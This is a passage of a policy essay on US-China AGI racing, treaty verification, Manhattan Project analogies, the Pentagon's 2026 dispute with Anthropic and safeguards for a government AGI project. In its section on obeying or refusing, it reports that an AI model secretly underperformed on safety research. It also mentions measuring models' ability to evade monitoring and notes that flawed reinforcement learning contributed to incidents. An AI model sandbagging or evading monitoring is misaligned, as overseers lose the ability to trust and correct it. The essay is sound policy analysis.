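People who favor racing can reply that these accidents came early enough to learn from, and that a careful country should be the one to learn from them. But the accidents happened at American companies that take safety more seriously than many of their competitors. The accidents make a high estimate of the risk more reasonable, though they aren't enough to tell whether the risk is above or below one in three.

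### Could each side check on the other?

Katzke and Futerman explain that arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see secrets that would help their own country in a war. The problem is smaller when military and civilian versions of a technology look different, and when the technology isn't used throughout the economy. AI as a whole meets neither condition, so they don't expect a treaty covering all of it to succeed.

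They think a ban on building superintelligence would be easier to check. Satellites can see the largest data centers, and a government could keep its other military computers at separate sites that inspectors would not visit. Whistleblowers, auditors and the chips themselves could provide more evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that estimate their position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers from the time signals take to reach them, or that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. They suggest these features mainly for catching smugglers, but the features could also help verify a treaty.

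Even imperfect inspections can make restraint the better choice. Suppose American officials initially think China is as likely to race as to hold back. They then carry out inspections that would catch a secret project 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 such cases, China would be holding back in 50 and racing in 50, and the inspectors would miss 10 of the secret projects. If they find nothing, the chance that China is holding back is therefore 50 in 60, or 83 percent, which is above the two-thirds that officials need to choose restraint in the example above.

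Inspections can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If China would quickly discover an American project and start its own, the United States could expect a payoff of 2 from cheating instead of 5, so it would do better to keep the agreement and get 4. But this works only if China discovers the project before it succeeds. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, China might not, so Aschenbrenner's concern about breakout is still the best argument against relying on a treaty.

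Verification is also getting harder. Katzke and Futerman warned that better algorithms could let a country build superintelligence with fewer chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, the threshold above which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. A treaty with that limit would not have covered them. Counting chips would still be worthwhile, because a country would need many chips to run a huge number of AI researchers.

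The two replies to the racing advocates differ on enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force, and they dismiss a voluntary pause because militaries want many of the capabilities it would prohibit. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of a race may be enough to make countries comply once leaders understand the dangers. That seems optimistic, given how strongly leaders may disagree about those dangers. The threat of sabotage could help by giving governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

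### Is China racing to build AGI?

How much trust China has earned is a separate question from how much the United States needs. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

The Chinese government's intentions are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a much more ordinary goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

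Chinese regulators' resistance to Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 also suggests that the government was not sprinting. If it had expected the next few months to decide the world's future, it would probably have taken all the chips it could get. It might have thought that relying on American chips was even more dangerous than going without them, but that reasoning fits a government preparing for a long competition.

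The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is ahead because it has invested in talent and funded research steadily. Even if this is right, steady funding is not a crash program to build superintelligence. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, question how real the race is and compare the American reaction to DeepSeek with the panic over Sputnik. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

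Xi's public statements suggest that he wants some cooperation. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called on the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold AI back. But a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader down, so Xi's statement is only weak evidence of restraint. Agreeing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would be much stronger evidence.

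The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September doesn't settle the question either, because it would not reveal a secret project, however useful it might be after an accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The governments also used different names for their new dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the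 dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that several of its companies want to build AGI, but there is little sign of a government-led sprint to build it. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States had begun one.

### What the Manhattan Project comparison leaves out

Many American scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. But in 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the American effort, the German army gave up on building one quickly. An opinion article in Common Dreams uses this history to argue against a second such project. The scientists could not have known at the time what Germany had decided, and assuming the best about Hitler would have been reckless. However, the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which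 shows how hard it is to stop a project after its original purpose is gone.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Gibbons says they are now everywhere in the debate; Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But she finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

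But nuclear missiles could kill millions within half an hour of a president's order, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people use it for an attack or a fraud. No government has ever released nuclear weapons to the public. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with these dangers, and a race would shorten the time available.

The historian Adam Tooze makes a different criticism in *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), a column for the Chinese news site Caixin. Private companies developed AI out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Tooze thinks comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes the present situation seem urgent but also reassuring, as if a responsible government were in charge.

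The Manhattan Project also had a clear finish, since the July 1945 test would settle whether the bomb worked. There is no agreed test for AGI, and a country that built it first would still have to keep improving it to stay ahead. An American government that started a race might therefore never feel safe enough to stop.

The criticism also applies to MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues modeled it on nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction was stable partly because each superpower could roughly count the other's missiles and knew what those missiles would do. Countries can't measure a rival's AI research even roughly, and they don't know what it will produce.

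### Limits proposed in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A company would not pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed similar limits on how far AI could surpass people, which would loosen as safeguards improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

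Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI published its own figures, even though competitors could use them to judge its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage.

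Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but he gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. One is that companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for success. According to iFeng's *Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 scored 137 to o3's 149 but had a lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

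Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies that could no longer improve the first stage would do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce AI that behaves in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

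A treaty would face the same problems. A limit depends on accurate measurement, and each company has to believe that the others are measuring honestly. American companies could try out methods that governments might later use. But if Chinese companies stayed out, only American companies would be holding back, which is the worst outcome in both games. Pachocki seems to recognize this. In September, Outlook Business reported his view that AI companies could not handle the risks alone and needed governments to cooperate with them.

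In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026), the British prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" among governments, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring them together in a way that an agreement among companies can't. Trump's opposition to global rules is an obstacle. The proposal also doesn't limit how capable AI may become, so a country could sign the compact and keep racing. The independent checks may be its most useful part, if they give the two governments practice at inspecting AI before they need to rely on inspections.

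## What values would a project built for dominance put first?

Even if the United States won a race without a war or a loss of control, the outcome would depend on what the people in charge cared about. Advocates of racing usually point to American ideals, but a project can declare those ideals while rewarding its staff for other values and training still others into its AI systems. The declared values are easy to check because officials publish them. The values a secret project would reward can only be inferred, mostly from the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows what values a government would train into a superintelligence, but the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows some of what the Pentagon wants from today's models.

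### What advocates and officials declare

NSCAI's 2021 report devoted a chapter to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. It described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent and said American agencies should set a different example. It recommended that agencies publish assessments of the risks their AI systems posed to citizens, that independent bodies oversee them, and that people harmed by an AI-assisted decision be able to seek redress. For instance, a traveler whom an airport system wrongly flagged as dangerous should be able to challenge the result.

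The commissioners looked to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for part of this oversight. The board is a five-seat agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of a board that Eric Schmidt also chaired. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people have to remain answerable for what a system does, try to reduce unintended bias, understand how the system works, test it for its intended uses and be able to switch it off if it does something unintended. These are sensible engineering standards, but they give little guidance on what the armed forces should use AI for, and a system for monitoring peaceful protesters could arguably meet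 all five.

Hegseth has given the 2020 principles less weight. In his January 2026 strategy, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he titled the passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered the "any lawful use" clause in it. He did not repeal the principles there, but he told officials to align existing AI guidance with the strategy.

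Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that tries to define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave too few staff to enforce the rules.

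Private advocates have stated their values too. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the China commission's AGI program, would prefer that American democracy have the technology rather than the Chinese government. Many people would agree, but a preference between two governments doesn't show how the American one would behave.

Aschenbrenner wrote that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are." A free society lets people try different ways of living and correct their mistakes, so nobody has to trust the winners to be wise. But the project he foresaw would allow little of this while it lasted. It would work in secret, under one chain of command, with no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes. The project is supposed to protect a pluralistic society, but the people running it would have to choose to restore that pluralism afterward.

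### What the Manhattan Project rewarded

How an institution treats people who might slow it down is a good guide to what it values. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know everything needed for the job "and nothing else." He began building huge plants before scientists had shown that the processes inside would work. He succeeded by the standards he cared about. The United States tested a bomb less than three years after he took over.

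Secrecy sometimes made the Manhattan Project more dangerous. In his memoirs, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a scientist visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found workers storing material in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. The Army had made sure they never kept enough in one place for a bomb, but it had not realized that much smaller amounts become dangerous in water. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain the physics, and engineers redesigned the plant. An AI project that kept its safety researchers apart from the people running its models could make the same kind of mistake.

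Groves did relax his rule where it obstructed the physics. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work freely with one another. Scientists who wanted to influence how the government used the bomb had less success. In June 1945, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, since the United States could not keep its monopoly for long.

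The officials advising President Truman had already recommended an attack without warning. They did ask four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, about a demonstration. The four replied that they could think of none likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard organized a petition to Truman, which 70 scientists signed. Groves held it back for more than a week, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

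Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. He was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Another physicist, Robert Wilson, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered, though the war with Japan was a serious reason to stay.

Secrecy also protected officials from the public. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom had not given informed consent. In April 1947 an official at the commission ordered staff to withhold documents about human experiments if they might cause bad publicity or lawsuits, even though a foreign enemy would have gained little from reading them.

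The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project, came to expect enthusiasm for its weapons programs as well as loyalty. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the commission held a hearing on his security clearance. The hearing board found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against him, partly because it considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners then revoked his clearance by four votes to one, citing his character and associations. The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. The hearing took place nine years after the war, at the height of American anti-communism, so it is better evidence about the commission than about Groves's wartime command.

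The Manhattan Project is not proof of how an AI project would behave, and AI researchers have more freedom than Groves's scientists did. In a 2022 RAND survey, about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. People with such concerns can change jobs or speak publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google did speak publicly in March 2026, when they filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. If they had worked on a secret government project, they might never have heard of the dispute.

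### Two centuries of restraint

Supporters of a government project can answer that the American armed forces have long been extremely powerful without seizing control of the government. George Washington gave up his command in 1783, and no American general has attempted a coup since. When Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in Korea, the Army obeyed Truman. Congress controls military spending, courts can hear complaints, and service members have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. The Chinese army, by contrast, answers to the Communist Party.

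The history of the Manhattan Project supports this defense. In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic program from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This brought an institution built in secret for military advantage under ordinary political control, although the commission kept many of the wartime project's habits.

The US military has a better record of avoiding coups than of respecting citizens' rights. The Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast in 1942, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy. In the 1960s, Army intelligence kept files on civilian protesters until a former officer exposed the practice in 1970. Civilian control could not have prevented the 1942 removal, because the president had authorized it. The norms that restrain the military can also weaken. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers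 of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

These restraints also depend on how many people it takes to carry out an order. Suppose a surveillance program needs 100 employees, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling the press. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is 63 percent. If AI lets five people run the program, the chance falls to about 5 percent, even though the law and the employees' consciences are the same. Either the AI system or someone outside the program would then have to supply the missing check.

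### Obeying, following the law or refusing

Suppose an official asks an AI system to use commercial phone-location data to list every American who attended a protest. An obedient system produces the list. A system that follows the law first checks whether the request is legal. It may well be, because federal agencies have bought data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A system able to refuse on ethical grounds might decline even if it predicted that a court would allow the request.

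Commanders have good reasons to want obedience. They can plan around a system that does what they tell it, and responsibility stays with the person who gave the order. A system that misjudged the situation and stopped defending a ship could get the crew killed, and an enemy might learn how to provoke a refusal. Hidden refusal would be worse. If a military system underperformed without telling anyone, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research, commanders might discover it only in battle.

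Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose a middle course in "Law-Following AI" (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that would break the law out of loyalty to their users. Punishment deters human henchmen, but a court cannot jail an AI system, and legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and want developers to build agents that refuse to violate those duties. They consider this especially important in government, where AI could replace employees who might refuse an illegal order.

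The proposal has the advantage that elected legislators would write the rules and voters could change them, so no company or machine would have to decide what is good. But someone would still have to interpret the law. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal. A system that accepted their opinion would have helped with the interrogations. If it had instead predicted how judges would rule, it might have refused, but it would then have been overruling the government's lawyers during an operation.

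Law can also be slow to catch up with technology, as the protest example shows. The proposal is a legal design, so it leaves open whether developers can make a very capable system follow the law when its user or its own reasoning gives it a strong reason not to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

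Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

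On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

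Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defense. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

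Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but it backed away from this claim. Its main remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary in a database of lawsuits, reports that Lin accepted the department's right to choose its own suppliers but struck down the label and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic.

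The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should be barred from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

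The department won the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered necessary.

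Katsas's reasoning matters because the written limits had no technical force. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them or directly see how the department used Claude, so a government worried only about contract terms could negotiate new ones or ignore the old ones. But the case suggests that the Pentagon has started to worry about what the developer has trained into the model, and a government with that worry will want a say in the training.

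Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October.

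Members of Congress have responded too. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions a defense bill provision that would forbid labeling an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

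The Pentagon's leaders objected to a private company setting limits on spying on Americans and on letting machines decide whom to kill. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon wants to do either, and many people who dislike both uses would agree that companies should not run the armed forces. But the department could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers. According to Lin's findings, it instead tried to make an example of Anthropic. Researchers inside a government project who raised similar objections would have much less protection than a company with its own lawyers and customers.

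### Officials and the public

If neither a company nor a machine should set the limits, the decision falls to elected officials and the security agencies that advise them. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an opinion post from 2025, predicts that national security officials will see AGI's importance before most politicians do, because they think constantly about the balance of power. It also quotes a distinction between cautious officials, who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades, and officials who would break the law for a cause, like those in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s who secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. This is a plausible guess about who might run a project, but it comes with no data on how common each type is.

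Pollsters know much more about the public. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI." Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording favored that choice because it included a benefit of care, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, but no comparable benefit of being first.

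Other polls had similar results. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's own organization, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9 percent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults that fall. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever build it.

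Expertise in AI does not seem to explain why advocates of racing differ from the public. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, 58 percent of 5,410 adults and 56 percent of 1,013 AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of national security officials the same questions, so the gap between them and the public is partly inferred from official documents. The polls show that Americans dislike haste, but none included a question about what people would want if slowing down meant that China got superintelligence first, which is how most advocates of racing see the choice.

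### Safeguards for a centralized project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* draws on interviews with experts to suggest how to make a government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, wants Congress to create a board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding, whereas scientists in 1945 could only advise. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions.

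She would also separate the people who estimate risks from the people who manage them. A team that has spent a year making a model safe has a motive to believe it succeeded, so a different team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Internal auditors would then examine how well the project was managing its risks. Before moving to the next stage, the developers would have to make an affirmative case that doing so was safe.

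Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. To trigger testing, OpenAI's safety framework used a doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Over the 100,000-fold growth that Aschenbrenner expected, those rules would trigger 16, 8 and 6 rounds of tests, respectively. If an intelligence explosion produced that growth in a year, OpenAI's rule would require a round about every three weeks and Google DeepMind's about every two months.

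For warnings too urgent for a scheduled report, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both leaders and technical staff would be able to trigger an emergency pause.

For slower disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints as well as record them. The person who raised the concern could stay anonymous while a representative argued their case. Franck and his colleagues had no such channel. It might not have changed the decision, but someone would have had to answer them.

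All of these measures take time, and several require more people to know the project's secrets, so they conflict with the speed and secrecy that a race rewards. The board would also depend on the government it was supposed to restrain. Its members would need security clearances, and Oppenheimer's case shows how officials can remove an adviser they disagree with by revoking his clearance. Congress could give the members fixed terms, protect their clearances and let them take objections directly to its own committees. The members would still have to be willing to stop the project when officials told them China was two months behind.

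## What a winner might do with lasting superiority

If a government project succeeded and its AI did what the people in charge wanted, the United States would have a power that no other country could match, and its leaders would have to decide how to use it. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949.

### The nuclear monopoly

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead in nuclear weapons would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999). They were about right, but other officials were too confident. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a 1949 intelligence report that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the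 report.

Bush and Conant thought that only international agreements could keep the country safe in the long run. In early 1946, Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson drew up a plan for an international authority to control the materials and plants needed to make nuclear weapons. This would make cheating easier to recognize, because any uranium plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

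According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee left out penalties so as not to suggest that it distrusted the Soviet Union. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch insisted on adding them. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls came into force.

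Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the authority while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether Stalin had too. They were also bringing their troops home from Europe, where he still had a large army. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals on December 31, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

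Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's conclusion, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They think the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan by mid-1946.

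Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain resembles Baruch's, except that the United States would offer to share the benefits only once it was far ahead. Stalin's refusal gives some support for waiting, because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept. But it also suggests that China would do everything it could to catch up before the offer came.

### Why the United States did not attack

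Some Americans wanted to use atomic bombs against the Soviet Union before it had many of its own. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) describes air planners who saw a large advantage in attacking first because no defense could stop every bomber. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarized the argument that America's effective superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink. That August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to secure peace. Truman's administration disowned the speech, and a few days later Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

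The United States also had practical reasons for restraint, besides moral objections. It had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without making the government surrender or stopping its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, the 1950 report that called for a large military buildup, similarly judged that the American nuclear arsenal could deliver a powerful blow but was "not sufficient by itself" to improve the country's position in the Cold War.

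Truman would also have needed a large army to occupy the Soviet Union, and the public had just demanded that he bring the wartime army home. American bombers depended on British bases, and European allies would have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack.

The decade after the four-year American nuclear monopoly is better evidence of American self-restraint than the monopoly itself. By 1954 the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 150, few of which could reach American cities. Eisenhower and his advisers discussed preventive war but rejected it in their official security policy in January 1955.

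A monopoly on superintelligence might remove several of these limits. A bomb can destroy a city but cannot search or govern it, so a conqueror needs soldiers and police. AI and robots could do much of that work, so the public's weariness of war would matter less. A winner might also have a gentler option than Truman, who had to choose between letting Stalin build a bomb and killing millions of people. If superhuman hackers could disable a rival's data centers without killing anyone, a president who would never order a massacre might still approve the operation, and then approve more like it.

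Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more of them add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI, and a country that falls behind cannot be sure that any particular amount of AI is enough. But a monopoly on AI would be harder to get and keep than a nuclear one, because private companies develop AI all over the world and much of the science is public.

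### Why superiority would have to last

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to stop superintelligence from spreading, a task with no obvious end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a similar commitment, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Almost every country that promised not to build nuclear weapons has kept its promise, which Asterisk treats as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread.

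But enriching uranium is still slow and expensive, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given AI system needs. At the threefold yearly improvement that Aschenbrenner estimated, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years, 400 after five and fewer than two after ten. The trend may not last that long, and the winner could try to keep the new algorithms secret. But if the trend lasts and the algorithms spread, the winner would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of computers in every country, and be strong enough to shut them down. A country that could do that would be close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, even if it wanted only to prevent accidents.

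The need for such control might end if defenses became good enough that a second superintelligence posed little danger. Advocates of nonproliferation seldom say how anyone would know this had happened, and the officials running the monopoly would have reasons to conclude it hadn't.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Dominant governments have usually lost power eventually because their leaders died, later generations wanted different things, or enemies defeated them. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change. A government could store a detailed record of its founders' values in AI systems, which do not age, and have those systems run its institutions. When a new question came up, officials or other AI systems could consult an unaltered copy of the original system to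 check whether its successors had drifted from those values.

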